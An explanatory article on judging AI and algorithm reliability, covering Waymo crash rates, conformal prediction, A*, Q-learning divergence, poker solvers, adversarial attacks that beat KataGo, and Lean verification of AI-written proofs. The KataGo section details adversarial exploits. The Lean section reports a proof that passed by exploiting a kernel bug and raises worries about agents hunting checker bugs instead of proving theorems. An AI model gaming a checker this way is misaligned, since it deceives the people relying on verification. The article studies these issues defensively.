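The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. Its study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's analysis, by contrast, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%.

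Waymo's injury-crash rates were similar in every city, between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles. The human benchmark varied far more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, partly because Waymo weights it towards the streets its cars use most. The two analyses may also count different kinds of crash. Either way, someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi in one of these cities has good evidence that the Waymo is less likely to be in a crash.

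The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's cars have driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. With one death, it rises to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not support a separate claim about deaths.

### Construction closures on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that another Waymo car had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway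 rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

These events are consistent with the 82%. Waymo says they involved no injuries or collisions, so they add no crashes to the count. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, and Waymo had offered freeway trips in California only since November 2025. Good results on city streets are weak evidence of how the cars will behave at a closed freeway lane, an example of the distribution shift that made the cow detector fail.

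In this case, each encounter with a road closure counts as one trial, however many miles the car drives. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which the car never enters the closure. A car could drive for a long time without meeting one, but engineers can stage closures on a test track or in simulation. Those tests count as evidence if the staged closures resemble real ones.

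Changes to the software are a further problem. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and a pause. Waymo then changed its system and resumed freeway rides from late July, but California's regulators say the cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles.

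Suppose a company replaced its software every 10 million miles and counted only the miles driven by the current version. If nobody died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Discarding the earlier miles is too strict when an update changes only one small part. But somebody has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

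### Choosing the error rate in advance

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of a system as it stands. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate, and the system meets it by giving several possible answers when necessary.

Suppose the shop wants a program to sort each refund request into one of six reasons for return. The program gives each reason a probability. The manager will accept a short list of reasons as long as the right one is on it at least 90% of the time. The method has four steps:

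1. Collect 99 past requests that played no part in building the program, and have staff record the right reason for each. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the right reason. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new request, list every reason whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every reason with a probability of at least 0.3.

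If the program gives a new request a probability of 55% for "damaged", 35% for "wrong size" and 10% for the other four together, the list contains the first two.

The guarantee comes from counting. The new request also has a score for its right reason, though nobody knows it yet, which makes 100 scores in all. If the new request is the same sort of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to come anywhere in the order from 1st to 100th. The list omits the right reason only if that score is above the threshold, which means that it ranks 91st or higher. The chance of this is 10 in 100. (Tied scores can only make it smaller.) With $n$ calibration cases and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

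$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

This argument holds even if the program is bad. A useless program that gave all six reasons the same probability would list all six every time, and the right one would always be among them. The guarantee covers how often the list contains the right answer, while the length of the list shows how useful the program is.

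The 90% is also an average over all requests. The list might include the right reason for 96% of routine requests but only 76% of disputes. If 70% of requests are routine and 30% are disputes, the average is 90%. If disputes grow to half of all requests, the average falls to 86%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The manager can calibrate separately for disputes, but only after recognising them as a group that needs it.

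The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With a single set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 cases by about one point. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the manager still needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula requires a score higher than any in the calibration set, so only a list of every reason meets the guarantee.

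Language models write free text, so there is no fixed set of answers to list. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto addressed this by making answers less specific. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration question, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then pick a threshold from the sorted list as before. With a target of 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that everything left in a new answer is correct. In their tests, the method met targets of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. An answer with every claim deleted also counts as correct, so users need to know how much text remains.

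The guarantee may not apply to questions unlike those in the calibration set. In 2025, Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues proposed SConU, which tests whether a language model's uncertainty about a new question is out of line with its uncertainty about the calibration questions. This can identify some of the questions unlike the calibration set, but it cannot catch one on which the model is confidently wrong in a new way.

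### Assumptions behind the numbers

The rule of three requires independent trials. If 3,000 clean requests came from only 60 customers, the upper limit could be as high as 5% instead of 0.1%. Conformal prediction has a slightly weaker requirement, that the cases be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Both methods also need test cases that come from the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Fraudsters make this requirement particularly difficult for the shop to meet. Once they discover a wording that gets an undeserved refund, they will send it repeatedly, and a failure that was rare in last month's inbox will become common.

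The system also has to stay the same. It can behave randomly, as many language models do, as long as the probabilities do not change. A shop that rents its model from a developer may not be able to ensure this, since the developer can update the model at any time.

The grader must also notice the failures. If it misses one failure in five at random, the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$, which is tolerable. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, such as replies that reveal another customer's address, even a million trials with no recorded failures would put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

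Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agrees that assumptions like these are normally wrong but thinks the calculation is still worth doing. If the evidence would be too weak even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too strong. For example, 500 tests of an agent without a failure can show at best that its failure rate is below about 0.6%, so they cannot by themselves support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

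## Guarantees of convergence and optimality

A proof about an algorithm can cover every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, which even a perfect success rate in trials cannot do. An algorithm terminates if it always finishes, is optimal if it always returns the best available answer, and converges if its answers approach a fixed answer the longer it runs.

Counting successes cannot establish convergence or optimality. A program that is still running after an hour might finish in the next minute or might never finish. A poor answer may also meet the success criterion just as the best one does, as a small route-finding problem shows.

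### Two ways to find a route

Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G and can go through either A or B. The route planner estimates the remaining distance from each of these places, perhaps using the straight-line distance.

| Route | Cost of first road | Cost of second road | Total | Estimate of remaining cost at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–G | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| S–B–G | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

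Greedy search always goes to the place with the lowest estimate, so it chooses A and reaches G at a cost of 11. This counts as a success if the criterion is reaching G.

A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, also takes account of the cost so far. It gives each partial route, ending at a place $n$, the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost so far and $h(n)$ is the estimate of what remains. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest score:

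1. The route to A scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the route to B scores 4 + 4 = 8, so A* extends the route through A.
2. This produces a complete route to G with a score of 11. A* does not stop yet, because the route to B still has a lower score.
3. It extends the route through B and reaches G at a cost of 8.
4. The lowest score on the list now belongs to a complete route, and A* returns it.

Both methods would have a success rate of 100% on a thousand maps like this one. A stricter criterion, such as finding the optimal route, would distinguish them, but the tester would need to know the optimum for every test map, which usually means running an optimal algorithm first. Even a perfect score would not guarantee an optimal route on a map outside the test.

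A short proof does cover it, provided that the estimates never exceed the true remaining cost. Let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest route, and suppose that A* is about to return a route with a higher cost $C$. Its list must still contain the beginning of a cheapest route, ending at some place $n$. If $h^*(n)$ is the true remaining cost from there, then

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \le g(n) + h^*(n) = C^* < C$$

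So the partial route to $n$ has a lower score than the route A* is about to return, and A* would have extended it first. This is a contradiction, so any route A* returns is optimal. A* also always finishes if a route exists, provided that each place has finitely many roads and every road adds at least some fixed positive amount to a route's total. Under these conditions, only finitely many partial routes can have a total of $C^*$ or less.

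If an estimate is too high, the guarantee can fail. Raising the estimate at B from 4 to 8 gives that route a score of 12, so A* returns the route through A, which costs 11. If no estimate exceeds $w$ times the true remaining cost, where $w$ is at least 1, then by the same argument the returned route costs at most $w$ times the lowest possible cost. Engineers sometimes inflate the estimates deliberately because this usually makes the search faster. With $w = 1.5$, they accept a route that may cost up to 50% more than the best one.

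### Learning from a table

A* needs a map with the costs already on it. An agent in reinforcement learning has to discover the results of its actions by trying them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state (the agent's situation) and an action. The number, $Q(x,a)$, estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward $r$ and lands in state $y$, it changes that one entry:

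$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.35.

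Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the average reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action.
- Rewards have a fixed maximum size, and $\gamma$ is below 1.
- The table has a separate entry for every state and action.
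- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. With a constant rate of 0.1, lucky and unlucky rewards would keep moving the entry about as much as they did at the start. Rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would shrink too fast, so the entry could stall before reaching the correct value.

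The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of the agent's experience, and the newest card is on top of the pile. When a player takes action $a$ in state $x$, they search down the pile for a card that records that action in that state, then toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability $\alpha$. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the table's starting value for that state and action. Watkins and Dayan show that the table after $n$ steps contains exactly the best results possible in the game with $n$ cards. As the pile grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real world, so the table's entries approach the real values.

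The agent can act at random while it learns, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. But the theorem describes only the limit of infinite practice, so it does not show how good the table is after a million steps. Also, no computer could store a table for a game like Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states.

### How estimates can run away

For large problems, developers replace the table with a formula or neural network whose parameters each affect the values of many states. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning might then fail to converge. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave what became the standard example. In its usual textbook form, it has six outer states and one central state. The policy under study always moves to the centre, and there are no rewards, so the correct value of every state is 0. The value of outer state $i$ is computed as $2w_i + w_0$, and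 the value of the centre as $w_7 + 2w_0$. Setting all eight weights to zero would therefore give the correct values exactly.

Suppose that $w_7$ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, so each outer state has an estimated value of 3 and the centre has 12. The discount is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.01, and every round updates all seven states. Since each outer state leads to the centre, its target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The update raises the outer states' weights, including the shared weight $w_0$. Raising $w_0$ also raises the centre's value, which sets the targets for the next round. The centre's own update lowers its value only slightly, because its estimate of 12 is close to its target of 11.88. The centre's estimate is about 13.1 after one round and more than a billion after 1,000 rounds.

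An agent that followed the policy would spend almost all its time at the centre, so the small downward corrections would far outnumber the upward ones. The trouble comes from updating the outer states as often as the centre. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the dangerous combination the "deadly triad":

- function approximation, in which states share parameters
- bootstrapping, in which the agent corrects one estimate by using another
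- off-policy learning, in which the training data come from different behaviour than the policy under study

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the divergence to updates that do not reduce any fixed quantity. Bootstrapping moves an estimate towards a target, but this can also move the target. On-policy learning is guaranteed to converge when the approximation is a weighted sum of features, as in Baird's formula. With other kinds of approximation it may still diverge, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example.

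Baird proposed updates that also account for how each change affects the target. According to *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*, these "residual algorithms" restore convergence when the mix of training situations stays fixed. However, an agent that mostly takes the actions it currently rates highest changes that mix as it learns.

### Why deep reinforcement learning works anyway

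In 2013, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It combined all three parts of the triad and still worked. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) investigated why. They trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each. With the rewards and discount they used, no true value could exceed 100 in size, so any larger estimate had to be wrong.

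With ordinary Q-learning, estimates above 100 appeared in 61% of runs, and many passed a million. But they typically fell back below 100, and none grew without limit. A network with many parameters may be able to correct the side effects of its own updates. In a two-state problem where the estimates diverged with one weight, they still rose sharply after a second weight was added, but then settled at the right values.

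DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally, so raising an estimate does not immediately raise its target. Variants that did this were the most stable in the experiment. However, this does not guarantee convergence, because in the two-state problem with one weight it only slows the divergence.

An agent can play well even when its estimates are wrong. It picks the action with the highest estimate, so if all its estimates are ten times too large, it makes the same choices. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for convergence, but an algorithm that breaks them may still converge. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated the updates mathematically to find when they bring estimates closer together. They then used this analysis to design a stable algorithm that does not need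 an older copy of the network. It performed near or above the best methods of the time on standard simulated control tasks.

For an agent trained this way, the success rate is a reasonable way to judge whether training worked. Developers can discard failed runs and keep a good one, and Atari games do not change their behaviour to exploit the agent's weaknesses, as a human opponent might.

### Exploitability

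If a program plays rock in every game of rock-paper-scissors, its win rate depends entirely on its opponents. It wins every time against people who always play scissors, but always loses to anyone who notices the pattern.

Exploitability measures how badly a strategy does against the opponent best able to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $v$ be the average payoff that perfect play secures and $u(\sigma,\tau)$ the payoff of strategy $\sigma$ against opponent $\tau$. Then

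$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Playing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

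A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In these two-player games, both strategies have zero exploitability. A player who uses either one cannot lose on average to anyone, if the players take turns in any favoured position. Tests against a fixed set of opponents cannot guarantee this, because a brittle agent can do well in them by taking advantage of one opponent's peculiar mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability for this reason.

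### Reaching equilibrium through regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, finds strategies close to equilibrium by having a program play against itself. The regret for an option is how much more the player would have won so far by always choosing it. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets, so the next move is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If both players follow the rule for long enough, their average strategies approach the equilibrium of playing each option a third of the time.

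Poker has far too many complete strategies to keep a regret for each one. CFR instead keeps regrets separately for every decision point, meaning every combination of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. It weights the results at each point by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player were trying to reach it. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret $R$ is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all the decision points $s$, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) writes as

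$$R \le \sum_{s} \max(R(s), 0)$$

The program can therefore reduce its total regret by working on each decision point separately.

Low regret implies low exploitability. Suppose that after many rounds, each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The best fixed reply to player 2's average strategy then earns at most $\varepsilon$ more than player 1 actually earned, and the same holds with the players reversed. Since one player's winnings are the other's losses, their actual earnings cancel out, so the two best replies together earn at most $2\varepsilon$. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states this as a guarantee that neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The bound on average regret is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

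### A poker program that almost nobody could prove beatable

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ after removing symmetries. The researchers used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation that resets negative regrets to zero so that an option that has done badly can return as soon as it becomes useful. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

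The team then calculated the finished strategy's exploitability exactly, as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Bowling and colleagues chose one thousandth as the threshold for calling the game "essentially solved". At that threshold, someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind through bad luck.

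They also played Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they knew. All figures are losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 9.2 | 37.1 |
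| Cepheus (2014) | 0 | 0.986 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost slightly less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, although the difference is about the size of the margin of error. It was also much more exploitable. An ideal opponent could have won more than half as much from it as from a player who folds every hand, which loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Its designers had solved the game in fragments, which allowed a more detailed strategy but removed the guarantee. Match results still reflected the general trend over the years, and most of the programs that lost less to Cepheus were also less exploitable.

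### Winning without a guarantee

Pluribus plays a much larger game, six-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. Its creators, Brown and Sandholm (2019), also used a form of CFR, but the proof that CFR reaches an equilibrium does not extend to six players. Even finding an equilibrium might not help. In their example, players choose positions on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes a position from it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

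Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals. Over 12 days, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. The professionals had money at stake and could track Pluribus's habits from day to day, so the result is better evidence than a win over opponents with no reason to look for weaknesses. In a separate test, two other professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

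Computing Pluribus's main strategy took 12,400 core-hours and cost an estimated $144. The calculation for Cepheus took about 900 core-years, more than 600 times as much computing time, for a far smaller game. Pluribus reduced the computation by treating similar hands and bets as identical, then searching for better moves during play. Nobody has shown how much an ideal group of opponents could win from it.

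### How opponents found a weakness in KataGo

Exploitability also cannot be calculated for Go, because the game is too large for anyone to work out a perfect reply. Researchers can still train an opponent to beat one particular program, and its results give a lower bound on that program's exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, so one might have expected such a strong program to have few serious weaknesses.

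The team trained an adversary, a program that played only against fixed versions of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. The first version was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

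After the team blocked that trick, further training produced a different attack. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, apparently because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The adversary won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

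Yet most amateurs could beat the adversary. It played Go poorly and won by exploiting a particular flaw in its opponent, so a player that beats a champion is not always stronger than an amateur. A win rate against strong human players would have revealed the flaw only if one of them had happened to try the same strategy.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against the adversary. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to check whether the original type caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

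| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

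The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The other adversaries all used versions of the ring. The one that won 81% used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat.

Each defence helped, but mainly against known versions of the attack. KataGo learned to beat almost every adversary it had trained against, and the new attacks succeeded less often when it searched more. But it had to learn the versions almost one by one, even though people see little difference between them. The other type of network had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which gives a program only one kind of opponent to learn from.

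KataGo's ordinary win rate is still a good guide for an amateur who wants a strong practice partner, but it would be a poor one for someone betting money on KataGo against any opponent. The refund shop is in the same position as the bettor because it has to deal with fraudsters.

### What a guarantee costs

Critics often object that guarantees rest on assumptions no real system meets, and they are partly right. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires unlimited practice and a table that is usually too large to store. A* finds the shortest route on the map, but that route may be unusable if a road has closed. Pluribus is one of the best poker programs ever built, but the convergence theorem for counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) does not cover it.

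A theorem about one algorithm may also not apply to a modified version. For large games, researchers have combined CFR and other game-theoretic methods with neural networks because they assumed ordinary reinforcement learning would fail. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches over more than 7,000 training runs on five large games. The game-theoretic methods did no better on exact exploitability than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely.

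Guarantees can also reduce performance. A* may run out of memory on a large map because it stores so many partial routes, and practical navigation systems often do better by processing the map in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even against someone who always plays scissors, while always playing rock would win every game. But Brown and Sandholm point out that the opponent can change strategy too.

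The theorems are still useful. A developer using A* can check that its estimates are never too high and, if some are, calculate how much worse the route may become. The Cepheus team could measure the finished strategy's exploitability directly, so they did not have to rely on the theorem's slow worst-case rate. Even when nobody can prove anything about the whole algorithm, it may be possible to check a single answer, for example with a machine-checked proof.

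### Contests and controlled experiments

Most algorithms have neither a useful guarantee nor a calculable worst case, so researchers have to test them. Hooker argued in *Testing Heuristics* (1995) that they were testing them badly. In the usual study, an author ran a new algorithm against older ones on standard problems and published if the new one won. This shows which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in many ways. The result may also depend on who wrote better code or spent longer adjusting the settings.

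Hooker thought the choice of test problems made this worse. Problems enter the standard collection through papers about algorithms that solve them well. New algorithms then have to do well on those problems to be published, so methods with different strengths tend to disappear. He cites a suggestion that interior point methods, now a standard way to solve large planning problems, might have seemed not worth pursuing if they had appeared a couple of years later, after older competing methods had improved.

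Hooker wanted researchers to vary one feature at a time and test explanations. His example is programs that decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to variables satisfies a list of logical formulas. Many of these programs pick a variable, try both values and repeat, and their speed depends heavily on which variable they pick first. Hooker and V. Vinay tested two explanations for why some rules for picking variables are better. The first was that good rules leave problems that are more likely to have a solution, and the second was that they leave simpler problems. They built a mathematical model of each explanation, derived predictions and tried the rules in otherwise identical programs. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. Because their programs were slower than some already published, the study would not have counted as a contribution if judged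 by speed, the usual standard.

Van Hasselt and colleagues used this approach to add to the theory of the deadly triad, varying each part separately. As they had predicted, wild estimates became rarer when the agent relied less on bootstrapping, and more common when the training data moved further from the agent's own behaviour. They had also expected larger networks to be more stable, but these produced more wild estimates. Comparing finished agents in a contest would probably not have revealed this, since a winning agent's design combines all these choices.

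Hooker objected to using contests for research but accepted that they suit the development of finished products. A company choosing between two route planners, for example, has little need to know why one is faster. He may have undervalued contests in research too, given how much speech recognition gained from shared tests and hidden data. Controlled experiments also have limits, because the researcher has to guess which features matter. Hooker notes that randomly generated logic problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, while practical problems with the same ratio vary enormously in difficulty. Some structures that matter in practice almost never arise at random, so an experimenter who does not think to include them would not see their effect.

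## Proving that a particular output or model is correct

We can be certain that an answer is correct even if the system that produced it is unreliable. If a language model writes out every step of a mathematical proof, a much simpler program can check the steps. The model may fail on most problems and produce something different each time, but the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

A low success rate matters much less when outputs can be checked automatically. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, which address 372 major open problems. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. A refund agent with that success rate would be useless, because staff would have to redo every request to find the few it got right, but a mathematician with an automatic checker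 can easily discard the failures. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 60 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one valid proof. Pass@k is therefore the right measure here, although more attempts don't help with a theorem that is beyond the model.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. The software checks every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could do this by hand, but there are too many steps (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

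Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is defined as even if it equals 2 times some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2l. By the distributive law, their sum 2k + 2l equals 2(k + l), which is even because k + l is a whole number. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the kernel can check proofs from an AI system that nobody trusts.

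Lean's usual tick beside a theorem doesn't guarantee that its proof is complete. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one still gets the tick. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing every axiom that a proof uses, which exposes such gaps. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberate attempts to cheat, and for both it recommends compiling the code in isolation and comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement.

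Volunteers went through these checks in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which took about a day:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
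2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Only one check called for mathematical judgement, and it covered a short statement and its definitions rather than 17 million lines.

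The fourth check used several programs because any one of them may have a bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. The developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault.

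Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of working out a proof. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a form of the true-or-false problem in Hooker's experiments. It has $n$ variables, and each condition can be met in three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

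In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text). Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most

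$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The $O$ allows for a constant multiplier, but because $\log\log n$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, the exponent still eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. This is enough to refute the hypothesis. Testing could not have shown this, because the hypothesis concerns inputs of every size.

The proof does not make the algorithm useful. With logarithms to base 2 and a multiplier of 1, the exponent is about 1.05$n$ for a thousand variables, 0.97$n$ for a million and still 0.66$n$ for $2^{100}$. The actual algorithm is worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Existing programs for these problems often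 solve practical cases with many thousands of variables, although nobody has proved a comparable bound for them. An engineer choosing a program should look at how often it finishes in time on typical cases, which is a success rate.

Fortnow explains that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The result also shows only that one argument for the hardness of the problems researchers had called hard has failed, not that those problems are easy. The proof does not predict whether the same model will solve the next problem; the model's success rate of under 10% is more informative about that.

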